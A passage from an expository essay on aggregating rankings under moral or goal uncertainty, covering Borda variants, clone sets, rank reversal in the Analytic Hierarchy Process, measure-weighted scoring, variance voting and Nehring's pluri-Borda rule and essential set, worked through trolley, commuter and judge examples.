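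The number of variants might be information if the hundred options were unrelated. One goal would then rank a below a hundred different plans, some perhaps very bad, while the other goals would get their second choice instead of their first. But if the hundred options are versions of b that waste more and more money, the smaller component's ranking shows only that it prefers b to a and less waste to more.

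A new option can be informative even if it belongs to a clone set. Suppose the commuter gives 51% of the weight to goals that rank taxi above bus above tram, 30% to goals that rank bus above tram above taxi, and 19% to goals that rank tram above bus above taxi. Without the tram, the taxi beats the bus by 51 to 49. With the tram, the bus wins with a score of 60 to the taxi's 4. The bus and the tram are clones, because no goal ranks the taxi between them, but the tram is not a wasteful version of the bus, since goals with 19% of the weight rank it first. The bus beats the tram by 81 to 19, while the taxi beats it by only 51 to 49. Nehring thinks it can be reasonable to switch from the first option to the second in a case with this structure, because the comparison with the third is further evidence for the second.

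### Copies in the Analytic Hierarchy Process

Researchers in multi-criteria decision analysis, the study of methods for choosing between options that differ on several criteria, have argued about copies since the 1980s. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) traces the dispute to an exchange between Belton and Gear (1983, 1985) and Saaty and Vargas (1984) about the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a widely used method developed by Thomas Saaty.

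This method uses ratio judgements instead of rankings. The user states how many times better one option is than another on each criterion (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025, *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*). In its original form, now called the distributive mode, the method turns these judgements into priorities that sum to 1 on each criterion, multiplies each priority by the criterion's weight, and adds up the results for each option.

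An agent whose goals only rank options would have to invent the ratios, and the choice of ratios can affect the result. Mazurek and Calvo discuss a NASA manual in which astronauts compared features of a planned space station by saying only which of two was more important. The manual translated "more important" as "twice as important". For six of the features, Mazurek and Calvo found that using a ratio of six instead of two reversed the order of the third and fourth.

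Belton and Gear showed that adding a copy of an option could reverse a ranking in the distributive mode. According to Schoner's *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (1991), they copied the preferred option. The same reversal occurs in a simple example where speed and cost have equal weight, a taxi is three times as good as a bus on speed, and the bus is four times as good as the taxi on cost. The user then adds a second bus that differs only in colour.

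| Options listed | Priority on speed | Priority on cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, with one bus | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.475 |
| Bus, with one bus | 0.250 | 0.800 | 0.525 |
| Taxi, with two buses | 0.600 | 0.111 | 0.356 |
| Each bus, with two buses | 0.200 | 0.444 | 0.322 |

The bus wins when one bus is listed, but the taxi wins when two are, even though every ratio between taxi and bus stays the same. The bus is strong on cost, but two buses split the priority there, so each gets 0.444 instead of 0.8. The taxi is strong on speed, and its priority there falls only from 0.75 to 0.6.

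Schoner shows that the new option need not be a copy. In his example, A and B tie at 0.5 each. He then adds C, which is worse than B on one criterion and equal to it on the other. A now gets 23/60, B 21/60 and C 16/60, so adding C makes B lose to A. If the two criteria only ranked the options, the Borda count would instead favor B, with 50 for B, 0 for A and −50 for C, because B gains points by outranking C. Both methods' results depend on which other options are included, and this gives little reason to think that either measures how good A and B are.

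Saaty and Vargas (1984) defended such changes in *The legitimacy of rank reversal*. According to Mazurek and Calvo's summary, they argued that changing the set of options may legitimately change the context of the decision. Their side's main example is scarcity. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, Saaty borrows a case from Corbin and Marley of a woman in a small town choosing between two hats. He gives style 40% of the weight and rareness 60%. Hat A is three times as good as B on style and equally rare, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Then the shop assistant finds a third hat identical to A. Because the woman does not want to see somebody else in the same hat, she now judges B six times as good as A on rareness. B now wins with about 0.51, while A and its copy get about 0.25 each.

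Her change of mind is reasonable, but it does not depend on counting the options, because her judgement of A against B has changed. If the hats were only ranked on each of her two goals, A would at first beat B by 40 to 0, since the two would tie on rareness. After the discovery, B would beat A by 60 to 40. A rule that compared the options in pairs, ignoring how many there were, would also switch to B.

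The hat is also a case of expansion. The town has a second hat of the same kind, and the woman might see someone wearing it whether or not she puts it on her menu. If she instead split A into "hat A, paid for in cash" and "hat A, paid for by card", the hat would be just as rare as before.

Schoner makes the related objection that if scarcity matters, the decision maker should add it as a criterion and compare the options on it directly, whether or not another option is added. He also doubts that the scarcity argument applies to all copies. Suppose someone prefers tennis to golf as a summer activity and then discovers hiking, which she rates the same as tennis on both enjoyment and exercise. Golf may now rank first, even though she prefers both tennis and hiking to it and discovering hiking has not made tennis less valuable.

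Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, later recommended the distributive mode when uniqueness is important and the *ideal mode* when it is not. The ideal mode divides each option's priority on a criterion by the best option's priority on that criterion, so the priorities no longer have to sum to 1. In the bus and taxi example, the bus gets (1/3 + 1)/2 = 0.667 and the taxi (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625, however many copies of the bus the user adds. A new option that is better than all the others on some criterion would change the divisor, which could still change the ranking of the existing options. Saaty and his colleagues avoid this by keeping the original best option as the standard and letting new options score above 1.

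They argue that rank preservation cannot be a general rule, because filling the universe with copies of something can lower its value. That may be true of hats, but it doesn't show that the distributive mode lowers the value by the right amount. Their claim that this mode always reverses the ranking when there are copies is too strong. If the bus were ten times as good as the taxi on cost, each of two copies of the bus would still beat the taxi, by 0.338 to 0.324. By offering two modes, they accept that the decision maker must know whether copies matter before calculating. Nehring's distinction between labels and pennies requires the same of an agent that has only rankings.

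### Evidence from a menu the chooser wrote

Schoner proposes a test that separates information from mere sensitivity to the menu. If a new option reverses a preference by providing information, he thinks the reversal should survive the option's withdrawal. He discusses Luce and Raiffa's example of a diner choosing between steak and salmon at an unfamiliar restaurant. The diner orders steak because he doesn't trust the cook with salmon. When the waiter mentions that frogs' legs are also available, the diner concludes that the cook must be good and switches to salmon. If the waiter then returns to say that the frogs' legs have run out, the diner still wants the salmon, because he still knows that the cook is good.

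This test seems too strict for the hat, which would become rare again if the shop destroyed the copy, but it is fair for a claim about evidence. The bus won because the commuter listed nine options in which she walks back before boarding it. If she deletes them, the taxi wins again. If those options had taught her that the goal of spending little favoured the bus more strongly than she had thought, she would still know this after deleting them.

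The sampling model explains why the nine added options taught the commuter nothing. It assumes that someone chose the other options without regard to where they would rank, but she listed these nine because each ranks just below the bus. In the ranking for the goal of spending little, nine options now fall between the bus and the taxi because she listed nine stops. An agent that can add variants at will can therefore make a preference look as strong as it likes.

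The same thing can happen when no one intends to influence the result. Someone who has spent a week planning a bus journey will know of many versions of it and only one version of the taxi ride. Her menu then depends on what she has paid attention to, so the distances in the rankings partly measure how familiar she is with each plan.

The information argument therefore supports a different procedure from applying the Borda count to whatever menu the agent has written. The agent would first choose a broad reference list, without looking at how its goals rank the options under consideration. It would then score each option by its margins over the entries on that list, and would not revise the list when it thought of another variant. The counterpart in the Analytic Hierarchy Process is what Saaty calls absolute measurement, which rates each option against standards set in advance. In Schoner's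 example, an admissions committee that works this way doesn't change its ranking of Monday's applicants when more applications arrive on Tuesday.

A fixed list would stop the commuter's nine stops from changing the result, unless they were already on it. But if she had listed the red and blue buses separately, each option's margin over the bus would count twice in its score. She would still need a way to decide how much of the list each kind of option should take up.

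## The view that each option should count by its size

An agent can give each option a size to settle how much of the list each kind of option takes up. When it splits an option, the parts share the original option's size, so a commuter who lists buses by colour gives them no more influence than if they were a single option. MacAskill and colleagues adopted this answer to the trolley case at Owen Cotton-Barratt's suggestion.

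### Sizes in place of numbers

The sizes come from a measure, which assigns a number to every set of options. No number is negative, the empty set gets 0, the set of all options gets 1, and the union of two sets with no option in common gets the sum of their numbers. This is called a probability measure, but the numbers need not represent how likely the agent is to choose each option. MacAskill and colleagues picture the possibilities as the area of a flat shape, with each option covering part of it.

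For each component, an option now gets the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. The agent multiplies this by the component's weight and adds up the results, as before. In terms of margins,

score of x = Σᵧ size of y × margin of x over y.

In Sophie's case, the original scores were 40 for doing nothing, 50 for flicking the switch and −90 for pushing the man. If each option has a size of 1/3, doing nothing scores (20 + 20)/3 = 13⅓, flicking the switch scores (−20 + 70)/3 = 16⅔, and pushing the man scores (−20 − 70)/3 = −30. Suppose Sophie lists the two directions of the switch separately and gives each a size of 1/6. Doing nothing has a margin of 20 over each direction, and two sixths of 20 equals one third of 20, so its score stays at 13⅓. The other scores don't change either, so she should still flick the switch.

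The same holds for any number of exact duplicates, even if their sizes are unequal, because only their total size matters.

MacAskill and colleagues add that their argument would also work if the three original options had unequal sizes. It would still protect Sophie against splitting, but the sizes affect which option wins. Let a, b and c be the sizes of doing nothing, flicking the switch and pushing the man. Doing nothing scores 20b + 20c, and flicking the switch scores −20a + 70c. Since the sizes sum to 1, the difference is

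20(a + b + c) − 70c = 20 − 70c.

Doing nothing therefore wins whenever pushing the man has a size below 2/7, or about 29%, which is only slightly less than a third. If Sophie had started with the four-option menu and given each option a quarter, doing nothing would have won by 15 to 12½, and further splitting would not have changed that result either. The measure preserves whatever division she starts with, so she still needs a reason to start from one menu instead of the other.

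Sizes also allow the Borda count to handle infinite menus. If infinitely many options rank below some option, the number below it minus the number above it may be undefined, but infinitely many sizes can have a finite sum. In the paper's example, the options below have sizes of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. Sizes also work when a commuter can leave at any moment between eight and nine. If equal stretches of time have equal sizes, a goal that ranks earlier departures higher gives a departure at 8:15 a score of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. On an infinite list of separate options, however, sizes that add up to 1 cannot all be equal, so the agent has to decide which options count for more.

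### Goals that supply distances

Some goals do measure the gaps between options but share no unit with the agent's other goals. For these, MacAskill and colleagues propose *variance voting*. A goal's variance is the average squared distance of the values it assigns to options from their mean. The agent rescales the goals until they all have the same variance, then chooses the option with the highest expected value. The rescaling is meant to give goals with equal weight equal influence.

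Splitting an option can also change this method's result, because variance depends on how often each value appears on the list.

| Option | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |
| Variance | 54 | 54 |
| Variance if D is listed twice | 59.2 | 66.2 |

After the split, the agent has to shrink the second theory's differences by about 5% to make the variances equal again. This can change the winner when the scores are close. If the second theory has 61% of the weight, D beats A by 13.42 to 13.12 before the split, but A beats both versions of D by 12.79 to 12.69 afterwards. With a measure, D has a size of 1/4 and each of its versions has a size of 1/8, so both variances stay at 54 and D still wins.

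An older method, proposed by the philosopher Ted Lockhart, treats the best option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. Duplicate options don't affect the result, because they don't change the best or worst value. But the method cannot handle a theory on which there is always something better or worse, such as one that counts every additional happy life as an improvement. Variance voting can handle many such theories if the options with extreme values are small enough.

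A measure does not remove every odd effect of the menu on variance voting. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, imagines an agent with ten options, of which only two are reasonable. One theory values these two at 100 and 95, and the other values them at 95 and 100. Both value the other eight at 0, except that the first theory values the tenth option at −10,000. The standard deviation of the first theory's values is then about 77 times that of the second's, so if the two theories have equal weight, the agent must follow the second. Tarsney finds it strange that a terrible option which nobody would choose should decide between two good ones. Making the terrible option smaller would not help, because as long as the two good options have equal sizes, any positive size for the terrible one gives the first theory the larger variance.

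Variance also matters for purely ordinal goals. As Tarsney describes it, MacAskill's thesis rescales each theory's Borda scores to the same variance, because a theory with ties otherwise spreads its scores less. In Sophie's case, the simple Kantian theory ties flicking the switch with pushing the man, so the rescaling multiplies its scores by about 1.15. With sizes of a third each, doing nothing then scores 16.4 and flicking the switch 15.1. On this method, Sophie should let the five workers die, even though she has not split anything. Her case is so close that a small change in how ties are treated reverses the result.

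### All conceivable options, or only those at hand

The agent must also decide which options the measure covers. A *Narrow* version of the Borda count uses only the options available in the present choice. A *Broad* version uses all conceivable options, so an option's score depends on everything each component would rank above or below it, including things the agent cannot do now. Tarsney notes that there are intermediate versions, such as one that covers every choice an agent faces during its life.

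The Narrow and Broad counts can disagree. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a manager hiring one of three applicants. Views with 30% of his credence rank A above B above C, another 30% rank B above C above A, and 40% rank C above A above B. If each applicant has a size of 1/3, C scores 6⅔, A scores 0 and B scores −6⅔, so he should hire C. But if A can no longer take the job, under a Narrow count he should hire B, who beats C by 60 to 40. This violates what they call *Contraction Consistency*, the principle that removing a losing option should not change the winner. A Broad count satisfies the principle because A remains a conceivable option, so every score stays the same.

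Narrow counts can also lead an agent through a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. Suppose the traveller holds a train ticket. The bus beats the train by 10 in the vote among her goals, so she swaps her ticket for a bus ticket. The plane beats the bus by 40, so she then swaps the bus ticket for a plane ticket. Finally, she is offered a ticket for a train that is slightly slower and more expensive than her original one. This train still beats the plane by 20, so she takes it and ends up with a ticket that every one of her goals ranks below the one she started with.

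The authors nevertheless tentatively prefer Narrow counts. To calculate a Broad score, an agent would need to know where an option ranks among everything conceivable, and they doubt that anyone could know this even roughly. An agent can at least approximate the options it has now. They also think Narrow counts deal better with theories that leave some options incomparable, since a little credence in such a theory might otherwise make it impossible to rank options overall.

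They give the objections little weight. They consider arguments from circular trading dubious and cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues that agents with circular preferences need not be exploitable in this way. Voting theorists also value Contraction Consistency because it makes strategic voting harder, but that reason does not apply to moral theories, which do not vote strategically.

Lockhart's method is also Narrow, and Andrew Sepielli raised a further problem for it. The same difference between two options can count for more under one theory than under another in one choice, but equally under both in the next. MacAskill and colleagues answer that their rules only provide a principled way to act when there is no fact about how the theories compare, so the rules cannot misrepresent such a fact.

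Two of the three authors take the opposite side elsewhere. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer the Broad version of variance voting, partly because every Narrow method of this kind leads to circular recommendations. They consider every menu the agent might face, weight each by its prior probability, and equalize the theories' expected variances. They use menus rather than a single list of all conceivable options because an option's value under a theory may depend on what else is available.

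An agent that writes its own menu has another reason to prefer a Broad count. Under a Narrow count, the manager could get B hired by leaving A off the list, because counting by size corrects for duplicates but not for omissions. A Broad count works like the fixed reference list from the previous section, with a size attached to each entry, so leaving an option off the present menu doesn't change any other option's score. But it requires the agent to know the sizes of far more options.

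### Where the sizes come from

In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill explains the idea with two plans. Drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking tea tomorrow at 3pm with one's left hand. Any measure gives the first plan at least as much space as the second, because the second is part of the first. This does not show how to compare drinking tea with drinking coffee, since neither is part of the other. Sophie faces the same difficulty, because flicking the switch, pushing the man and doing nothing are separate options, none of which is part of another.

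Tarsney's first objection is that the Borda count treats ordinal theories as if they contained hidden distances. If a theory contains only a ranking, he sees no reason why an option that is third from last should earn exactly twice as many points as one that is second from last.

Adding a measure changes these distances without explaining them. If a component ranks x above y, x's lead over y is now

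size of x + size of y + 2 × total size of the options between them.

The distance from lying to murder would still depend on which acts fall between them, and now also on the sizes of those acts. A defender could adapt the reply to Sepielli and say that the distances only help the agent decide and do not describe the theory. The agent would still need a reason to use one set of sizes rather than another.

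His second, later objection is to the measure itself. He doubts that there is any natural way to define it without making the result depend implausibly on empirical facts that have no bearing on the choice. The rule is meant to depend on how each theory ranks the options and how much credence the agent gives that theory. A measure adds a third factor. If the sizes depend on physical features of the situation, changing those features can change what the agent should do, even if every theory ranks the options exactly as before.

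Sophie's case shows how this could happen, because the result turns on whether pushing the man has a size above or below 2/7. Here are some ways in which she might set the sizes:

- She could measure the range of bodily movements that would carry out each option. On a wide bridge, she can do nothing in countless ways, by standing, sitting or walking about, while only a few movements would push the man. His share would then be small, and she should let the five workers die. In a cramped signal box, where she can hardly move without touching either him or the switch, his share might exceed 2/7, and she should save them.
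- She could give equal sizes to the objects she might use. Installing a second switch that does the same thing as the first would then reduce the man's share, just as splitting the option did before there was a measure.
- She could use the probability that she would choose each option if she acted out of habit. A gentle person, who would almost never push anyone, should then do nothing. Somebody with a habit of pushing people should flick the switch.

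The width of the bridge, the number of switches and Sophie's habits don't matter under any of the three theories. Yet each method produces a proper measure, in which the sizes of a divided option's parts add up to the size of the whole. The requirement that solved the problem of duplicates therefore cannot rule out any of these methods.

One possible reply is that the agent needs only approximate sizes, which is true in some cases. As long as each of her three verdicts has some size, the judge should call a retrial, because a retrial beats acquittal and beats conviction by the same margin as acquittal does. When one option does at least as well as its rivals in every comparison, the agent can ignore the measure. In Sophie's case, neither of the two leading options does so, and a guess of 30% for pushing the man leads to a different act from a guess of 28%.

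Another reply is that anyone who works with options has to decide somehow what counts as a single option. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney admits that he has no fully worked-out answer to which properties should distinguish one possible option from another. But the question is more pressing for a rule that adds up sizes than for the pairwise rule he favours, because neither option in a pairwise contest gains anything from being larger.

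A defender could also accept the dependence and argue that some of these facts are relevant, for instance because they indicate how much an agent can control. The defender would need an argument for each fact, and in Sophie's case would have to explain why more room on the bridge is a reason to let five people die.

### Uneven detail

The variants so far have been exact duplicates. Sizes work less well when every component ranks one version of an option above another. In Nehring's choice between two projects, 40% of the weight prefers a and 60% prefers b. If each project has a size of 1/2, a scores half of −20 percentage points, which is −10, and b scores 10.

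Now the agent divides a into the original plan and a variant that wastes a little money, each with a size of 1/4. The original still gets −10 from its comparison with b, but its margin of 100 over the wasteful variant adds 25 at a size of 1/4, for a total of 15. The score of b stays at 10 because a's two versions have the same total size as before, so a now wins. If the agent divides b in the same way, b's better version also gains 25 and b wins again.

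| Menu | Best version of a | Best version of b | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b, undivided | −10 | 10 | b |
| a in two versions | 15 | 10 | a |
| b in two versions | −10 | 35 | b |
| both in two versions | 15 | 35 | b |

The winner therefore depends on whether the agent describes both projects in the same detail, even though the measure gives the correct total sizes throughout. Uneven detail also reverses the result in the trolley case. Suppose Sophie distinguishes doing nothing quietly from doing nothing while jeering at the workers, and gives each a size of 1/6. All three theories rank the jeering version just below the quiet one. Doing nothing quietly then scores 30, and flicking the switch scores 16⅔. If she also adds the option of flicking the switch while jeering, flicking it quietly rises to 33⅓ and wins.

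The measure does, however, limit how much an agent can gain in this way. The best version of a plan gains the combined size of its worse versions, which can never exceed the size of the whole plan. The ordinary Borda count has no such limit. Under that count, the commuter made the bus win by adding nine wasteful variants, although only 10% of her weight preferred it to the taxi. Under the measure, if bus and taxi each have a size of 1/2 and she divides the bus into ten equal versions, the best bus scores 5 and the taxi 40. Even with a thousand versions, the best bus could not score above 10. Likewise, the judge could convict the defendant under the ordinary count by adding two pointless delays. Under the measure, if conviction has a size of 1/3, no number of delays can raise its score above 13⅓, which is less than the retrial's 22⅔.

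With two plans, one plan's lead over the other before any splitting equals its margin, whatever their sizes, because the sizes sum to 1. The trailing plan can therefore win only if its size is greater than the margin against it. For example, a plan with a size of 1/2 can overtake its rival if more than 25% of the weight prefers it.

How easily it does so depends on how the agent divides its size. MacAskill and colleagues note that the parts of a split option need not be equal. This is harmless for exact duplicates, but with ranked versions, unequal parts let the agent change the outcome using fewer versions. If 30% of the weight prefers a, its best version needs to gain more than 40 points, which takes six equal versions. But a single wasteful version with nine tenths of the project's size adds 45 points, and a wins by 25 to 20.

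An agent could try to avoid this by comparing averages. The two versions of option a score 15 and −35, which average −10, the same as a's score before the split. But the agent would need to know which versions belong to the same plan, and it can't tell this from the rankings. If it grouped unlike options, it would also penalise a plan for bad ways of carrying it out that nobody would choose.

A defender of the measure might answer that the agent should not be free to choose the level of detail. If possibilities are pictured as an area, every way of acting is there from the start, and a plan is a region that contains all its versions. Dividing only one plan into versions would then give an incomplete description.

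Full detail does remove that mistake, but it gives the sizes even more influence. Let p be the share of the weight that prefers a to b, and m the size of a. Suppose the components agree on how to rank the versions within each plan, and that each plan's best version takes up very little of it. The best version of a then beats nearly all of a by the largest possible margin, and so on for b. As proportions, their scores are close to

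best version of a: m + (1 − m)(2p − 1)

best version of b: (1 − m) + m(1 − 2p).

Subtracting the second from the first gives 2(p + m − 1), so a wins if p + m is greater than 1. If the plans have equal sizes, the one with more weight behind it wins, as it should when there are only two. Otherwise, the larger plan's extra size works like extra votes. If bus rides made up 95% of the commuter's possibilities, because she can dawdle in so many ways before reaching a bus stop, then on this view she should take the bus even though goals with 90% of the weight prefer the taxi.

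## The view that the preferences themselves should set the weights

When an agent takes the sizes of its options from somewhere outside the rankings, what Sophie should do can depend on the width of a bridge. Nehring avoids this by calculating the sizes from the rankings themselves. In his *generalised Borda rule*, an option's score is the same weighted average of its margins as under a measure, but with an *index weight* in place of each option's size. The index weights are never negative and sum to 1. An *index* is any method of calculating them from the menu and the components' rankings, so they can change whenever either does. An option's index weight determines how much comparisons with that option count, not how much support the option has, so an option can win with an index weight of zero. The plain Borda count is the special case in which every option on the menu has the same index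 weight.

### Why a weighted average

Nehring's argument for rules of this form starts from ordinal dominance, where one option has a larger margin than another against everything on the menu. He takes this to be a decisive reason to reject the dominated option, and this principle is enough to rule out plurality. Suppose four goals have 25% of the weight each. Each ranks a different plan first, all four rank a fifth plan second, and their remaining rankings leave the four favourites tied with one another. The fifth plan beats every favourite by 75 to 25, so it dominates all of them, but plurality cannot choose it because no goal ranks it first.

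He then extends the test to lotteries, which pick an option at random with fixed probabilities. A lottery's margin over an option is the average margin of the options it might pick. An option is *ordinally efficient* if no lottery has a larger margin than that option does over every option on the menu.

A lottery can dominate an option that no single option dominates. In an example from Nehring's 2023 lecture, A, B and C form a cycle in which each beats the next by 33 points, and D loses to all three by a small margin, say 5. None of the three dominates D, because each loses to another by far more than 5. But a lottery that gives each of the three an equal chance has a margin of 0 over A, B and C, and of 5 over D. D's own margins are −5, −5, −5 and 0, so the lottery dominates it. The *minmax* rule, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, would choose D even though it loses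 to every other option.

Geometry links efficiency to weighted averages. Each lottery corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its margins over the options on the menu. These points form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The points that beat option a on every coordinate form another convex set. If a is efficient, the two sets do not meet, so a flat surface separates them. The surface's coefficients can't be negative, because the points better than a extend upwards without limit on every coordinate. Scaled to sum to 1, the coefficients are index weights under which no option scores higher than a. Conversely, if some index weights give a the highest score, no lottery can beat a on every coordinate, because that lottery would then have a higher weighted average.

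Nehring argues that using lotteries does not bring in attitudes to risk, which a merely ordinal goal does not have. He reasons that if a component's weight is the probability that its ranking is the right one, a margin is a difference between two probabilities, and averaging over a lottery produces another such difference. He adds that without distances between options, there is no basis for defining risk aversion. He is less certain about dominance itself. He admits that he cannot prove that no other fact about the rankings could outweigh it, and relies on the lack of a convincing candidate.

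Even if we accept all this, efficiency determines only the form of the rule and leaves the weights open. The traveller's train, plane and bus are all efficient. The train wins if she puts all the index weight on the plane, the plane wins if she puts it all on the bus, and the bus wins if she puts it all on the train.

### Conditions on the index

Nehring calls it a wide open question what the best index would be, so he proposes conditions that a good one should meet. Three of them are mild, and equal index weights satisfy them too:

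- Every option that some component ranks first has some index weight.
- A small change in the components' weights changes the index weights only slightly.
- Removing an option with no index weight leaves the other index weights as they were.

He adds two conditions to deal with splitting. The first, which he calls *Pareto irrelevance*, gives no index weight to an option if every component ranks it below the same alternative. The second, *cloning invariance*, keeps the total index weight of a clone set the same however many of its members the agent lists.

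Pareto irrelevance is enough to deal with inferior variants. In the choice between two projects, 40% of the voting weight favors *a* and 60% favors *b*. Adding a single inferior variant of *a* puts *a* ahead by 80 to 40 under the plain Borda count. If inferior variants have no index weight, each project's score depends only on its margin over the other, and *b* leads by 20 points however many variants are added and however the index divides its weight between the two projects.

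But an agent could get around Pareto irrelevance by adding variants that almost every component dislikes, but not all. Suppose the commuter gives 89% of the weight to arriving early, 10% to spending little and 1% to getting some exercise. The exercise goal ranks walking back nine stops before boarding the bus above walking back eight, and so on down to the bus from her own stop, with the taxi last. No option on this menu is worse than another on every goal. If she divided the index weight equally among all eleven options, the bus from her own stop would score 73.1 and the taxi 70.9, so the bus would win even though the goal with 89% of the weight ranks the taxi above it.

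The ten ways of taking the bus form a clone set, so cloning invariance applies to them. It requires their total index weight to equal the weight the bus would have if it were listed only once. The taxi has the same margin over each of them, so its score stays the same however many she lists. In general, under an index of this kind, clones don't affect the scores of options outside their set.

As under a measure, though, a clone still gains by beating other members of its own set. Nehring's guarantee against cloning therefore covers only *equal clones*, where the margin between any two members is zero. These include exact duplicates and clones on which the components disagree evenly. In his 2023 lecture, he narrows the guarantee to *exchangeable* clones, meaning that swapping their names in any way leaves the overall collection of rankings and their weights unchanged.

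### The pluri-Borda rule

The *plurality index* is a simple index that meets all five conditions. It sets an option's index weight equal to the share of total weight held by the components that rank it first. Nehring calls the resulting rule *pluri-Borda*. If two components are drawn at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, then the higher an option's score, the more likely the first component is to prefer it to the second component's favourite, counting a tie as half.

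In the judge's case, the index weights are 35% for convicting, 34% for a retrial and 31% for acquitting. The retrial beats conviction by 30 and acquittal by 38, so it scores 0.35 × 30 + 0.31 × 38, or about 22. Acquittal scores about −2 and conviction about −20. Adding pointless delays to the conviction has no effect, since no theory ranks a delayed conviction first. With the two projects, b scores 0.4 × 20 = 8 and a scores 0.6 × −20 = −12, no matter how many inferior variants of a are added. For the commuter who values exercise, the nine ways of walking back have a combined index weight of 1%, and the taxi wins easily.

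Two conditions, Pareto irrelevance and *mixture invariance*, are enough to single out this index. Mixture invariance applies when two groups of components are pooled. If one group makes up a third of the pool and the other two thirds, the pool's index weights must equal one third of the first group's weights plus two thirds of the second group's.

The proof starts with the case where all components have the same ranking. They all prefer their shared favourite to every other option, so by Pareto irrelevance the favourite has all the index weight. Any other collection of components is a mixture of groups that each agree on a ranking. By mixture invariance, each group contributes its own share of the weight to its favourite, and adding up these contributions gives the plurality index.

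Mixture invariance is the more doubtful of the two. It requires that a component's contribution to the index not depend on the other components' rankings. Nehring does not claim in his 2018 working paper that the plurality index is ideal, and his 2023 lecture contains a reason for doubt. A goal's first choice can be defined without distances, but that does not show that first choices deserve a special role when an agent knows nothing about distances. In the example of four goals with a shared second choice, the fifth plan wins under pluri-Borda but has no weight as a comparison for the other plans, even though every goal ranks it second.

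One argument for Pluri-Borda is that it can use evidence that pairwise contests leave out. The 2023 lecture includes an example about doing as much as necessary of something unwelcome. Suppose the traveller must decide how much time to allow for reaching the station, from nothing to two hours. The components' ideals are spread evenly over that range, and every component would rather allow too much time than too little. An hour is the middle ideal, and no other allowance beats it head to head. Pluri-Borda chooses 80 minutes. The two tie against each other, but two thirds of the weight prefers 80 minutes to any longer allowance, while only half prefers an hour to that same allowance.

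The plain Borda count also chooses 80 minutes if she lists the possible times evenly. But she could move its choice almost anywhere by listing some stretches of time in finer detail than others. Pluri-Borda's choice stays at the point where goals with two thirds of the weight have lower ideals, because its index depends on the ideals and not on how many options she lists. Nehring knows of no other rule in the literature that is ordinally efficient, ignores Pareto-dominated options and equal clones, and almost always picks a single winner.

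Pluri-Borda changes the result in Sophie's case. Nehring assumes rankings without ties, but one can extend his index by letting a component divide its share among options tied for first. Doing nothing then has an index weight of 60%, flicking the switch 40%, and pushing the man none. Doing nothing scores 8 and flicking the switch −12, so Sophie should let the five workers die. Splitting the switch into two directions makes no difference, because utilitarianism divides its 40% between them. Under the plain Borda count, comparisons with pushing the man had put flicking the switch ahead. Pluri-Borda gives those comparisons no weight, because no theory ranks pushing him above flicking the switch.

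### Two costs

Pluri-Borda is not fully independent of clones, and Nehring proves that no continuous index can be if it gives weight to every option that some goal ranks first. The commuter's choice between taxi, bus and tram shows why. Suppose first that the goals favouring the taxi have 50% of the weight, those favouring the bus 30%, and those favouring the tram 20%. The taxi ties with both of the others, but the bus beats the tram by 80 to 20. Any index weight on the tram therefore puts the bus ahead of the taxi, and the tram must have some weight because some goals rank it first.

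If the taxi's share now rises slightly above 50%, the index weights and the margins change only slightly, so the bus still wins. Without the tram, however, the taxi would beat the bus. Since bus and tram are clones, adding a clone has changed the winner from taxi to bus. With the 51%, 30% and 19% used earlier, pluri-Borda gives the bus 10.8 and the taxi 1.0. The same argument shows that such a rule sometimes rejects an option that beats every other head to head, as the taxi does here.

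Nehring accepts this result because he counts the bus's large win over the tram as further evidence for the bus. The clone set's total index weight is the same with or without the tram, so nothing gains influence by being counted twice. This gives an agent a reason to consider Tideman's criterion too strict, but only if the agent already agrees that an indirect comparison within a clone set is evidence about an outside option.

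The other drawback is harder to accept. Nehring proves that if the index also satisfies Pareto irrelevance, the rule violates *monotonicity*, the requirement that raising a winning option in a goal's ranking never makes it lose. Suppose the bus is winning, and the goals with 19% of the weight, which ranked the tram first, move the bus above the tram and change nothing else. Every goal now ranks the tram below the bus, so the tram loses its index weight. The taxi then beats the bus by 51 to 49.

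Nehring answers that monotonicity seems compelling only because we imagine everything else staying the same. If the index weights were fixed, ranking the bus higher could only help it. But the change also affects which comparisons are worth counting, and he sees no reason why this effect could never outweigh the first. Under the plurality index, if the goals that rank the tram first switch gradually, the taxi takes over once the tram's share falls to about 2%.

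His explanation is consistent, but it depends on Pareto irrelevance being right about the tram. Anyone could have predicted how the goals would rank a wasteful version of a project, but not necessarily that they would all prefer the bus to the tram. It is odd to count an 81 to 19 win over the tram as evidence for the bus but to ignore a unanimous one.

### The essential set

An agent that wants full independence of clones can use a different index. Dutta and Laslier (1999), in *Comparison functions and choice correspondences*, imagine a game in which two players each name an option, and each player's payoff is the margin of their option over the other's. A *maximal lottery* is a random way of playing this game that does not lose on average to any option. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one always exists. The *essential set* contains every option with positive probability in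 some maximal lottery.

If one option beats every other head to head, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1 and it is the only member of the essential set. Otherwise, the set has at least three members unless there are ties. The traveller's maximal lottery gives the train a probability of 4/7, the plane 1/7 and the bus 2/7. Against the train, for example, the plane loses by 20 and the bus wins by 10, but the bus is twice as likely as the plane, so the average margin is zero.

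Nehring shows that the essential set is also a generalised Borda rule, with a maximal lottery as its index. With these weights, every option in the set scores zero and every other option scores below zero. The three rules disagree in several of the cases discussed so far.

| Case | Plain Borda | Pluri-Borda | Essential set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | retrial | retrial | retrial |
| Sophie, switch listed once | flick the switch | do nothing | do nothing |
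| Traveller | plane | plane | train, plane, bus |
| Commuter (51%, 30%, 19%) | bus | bus | taxi |

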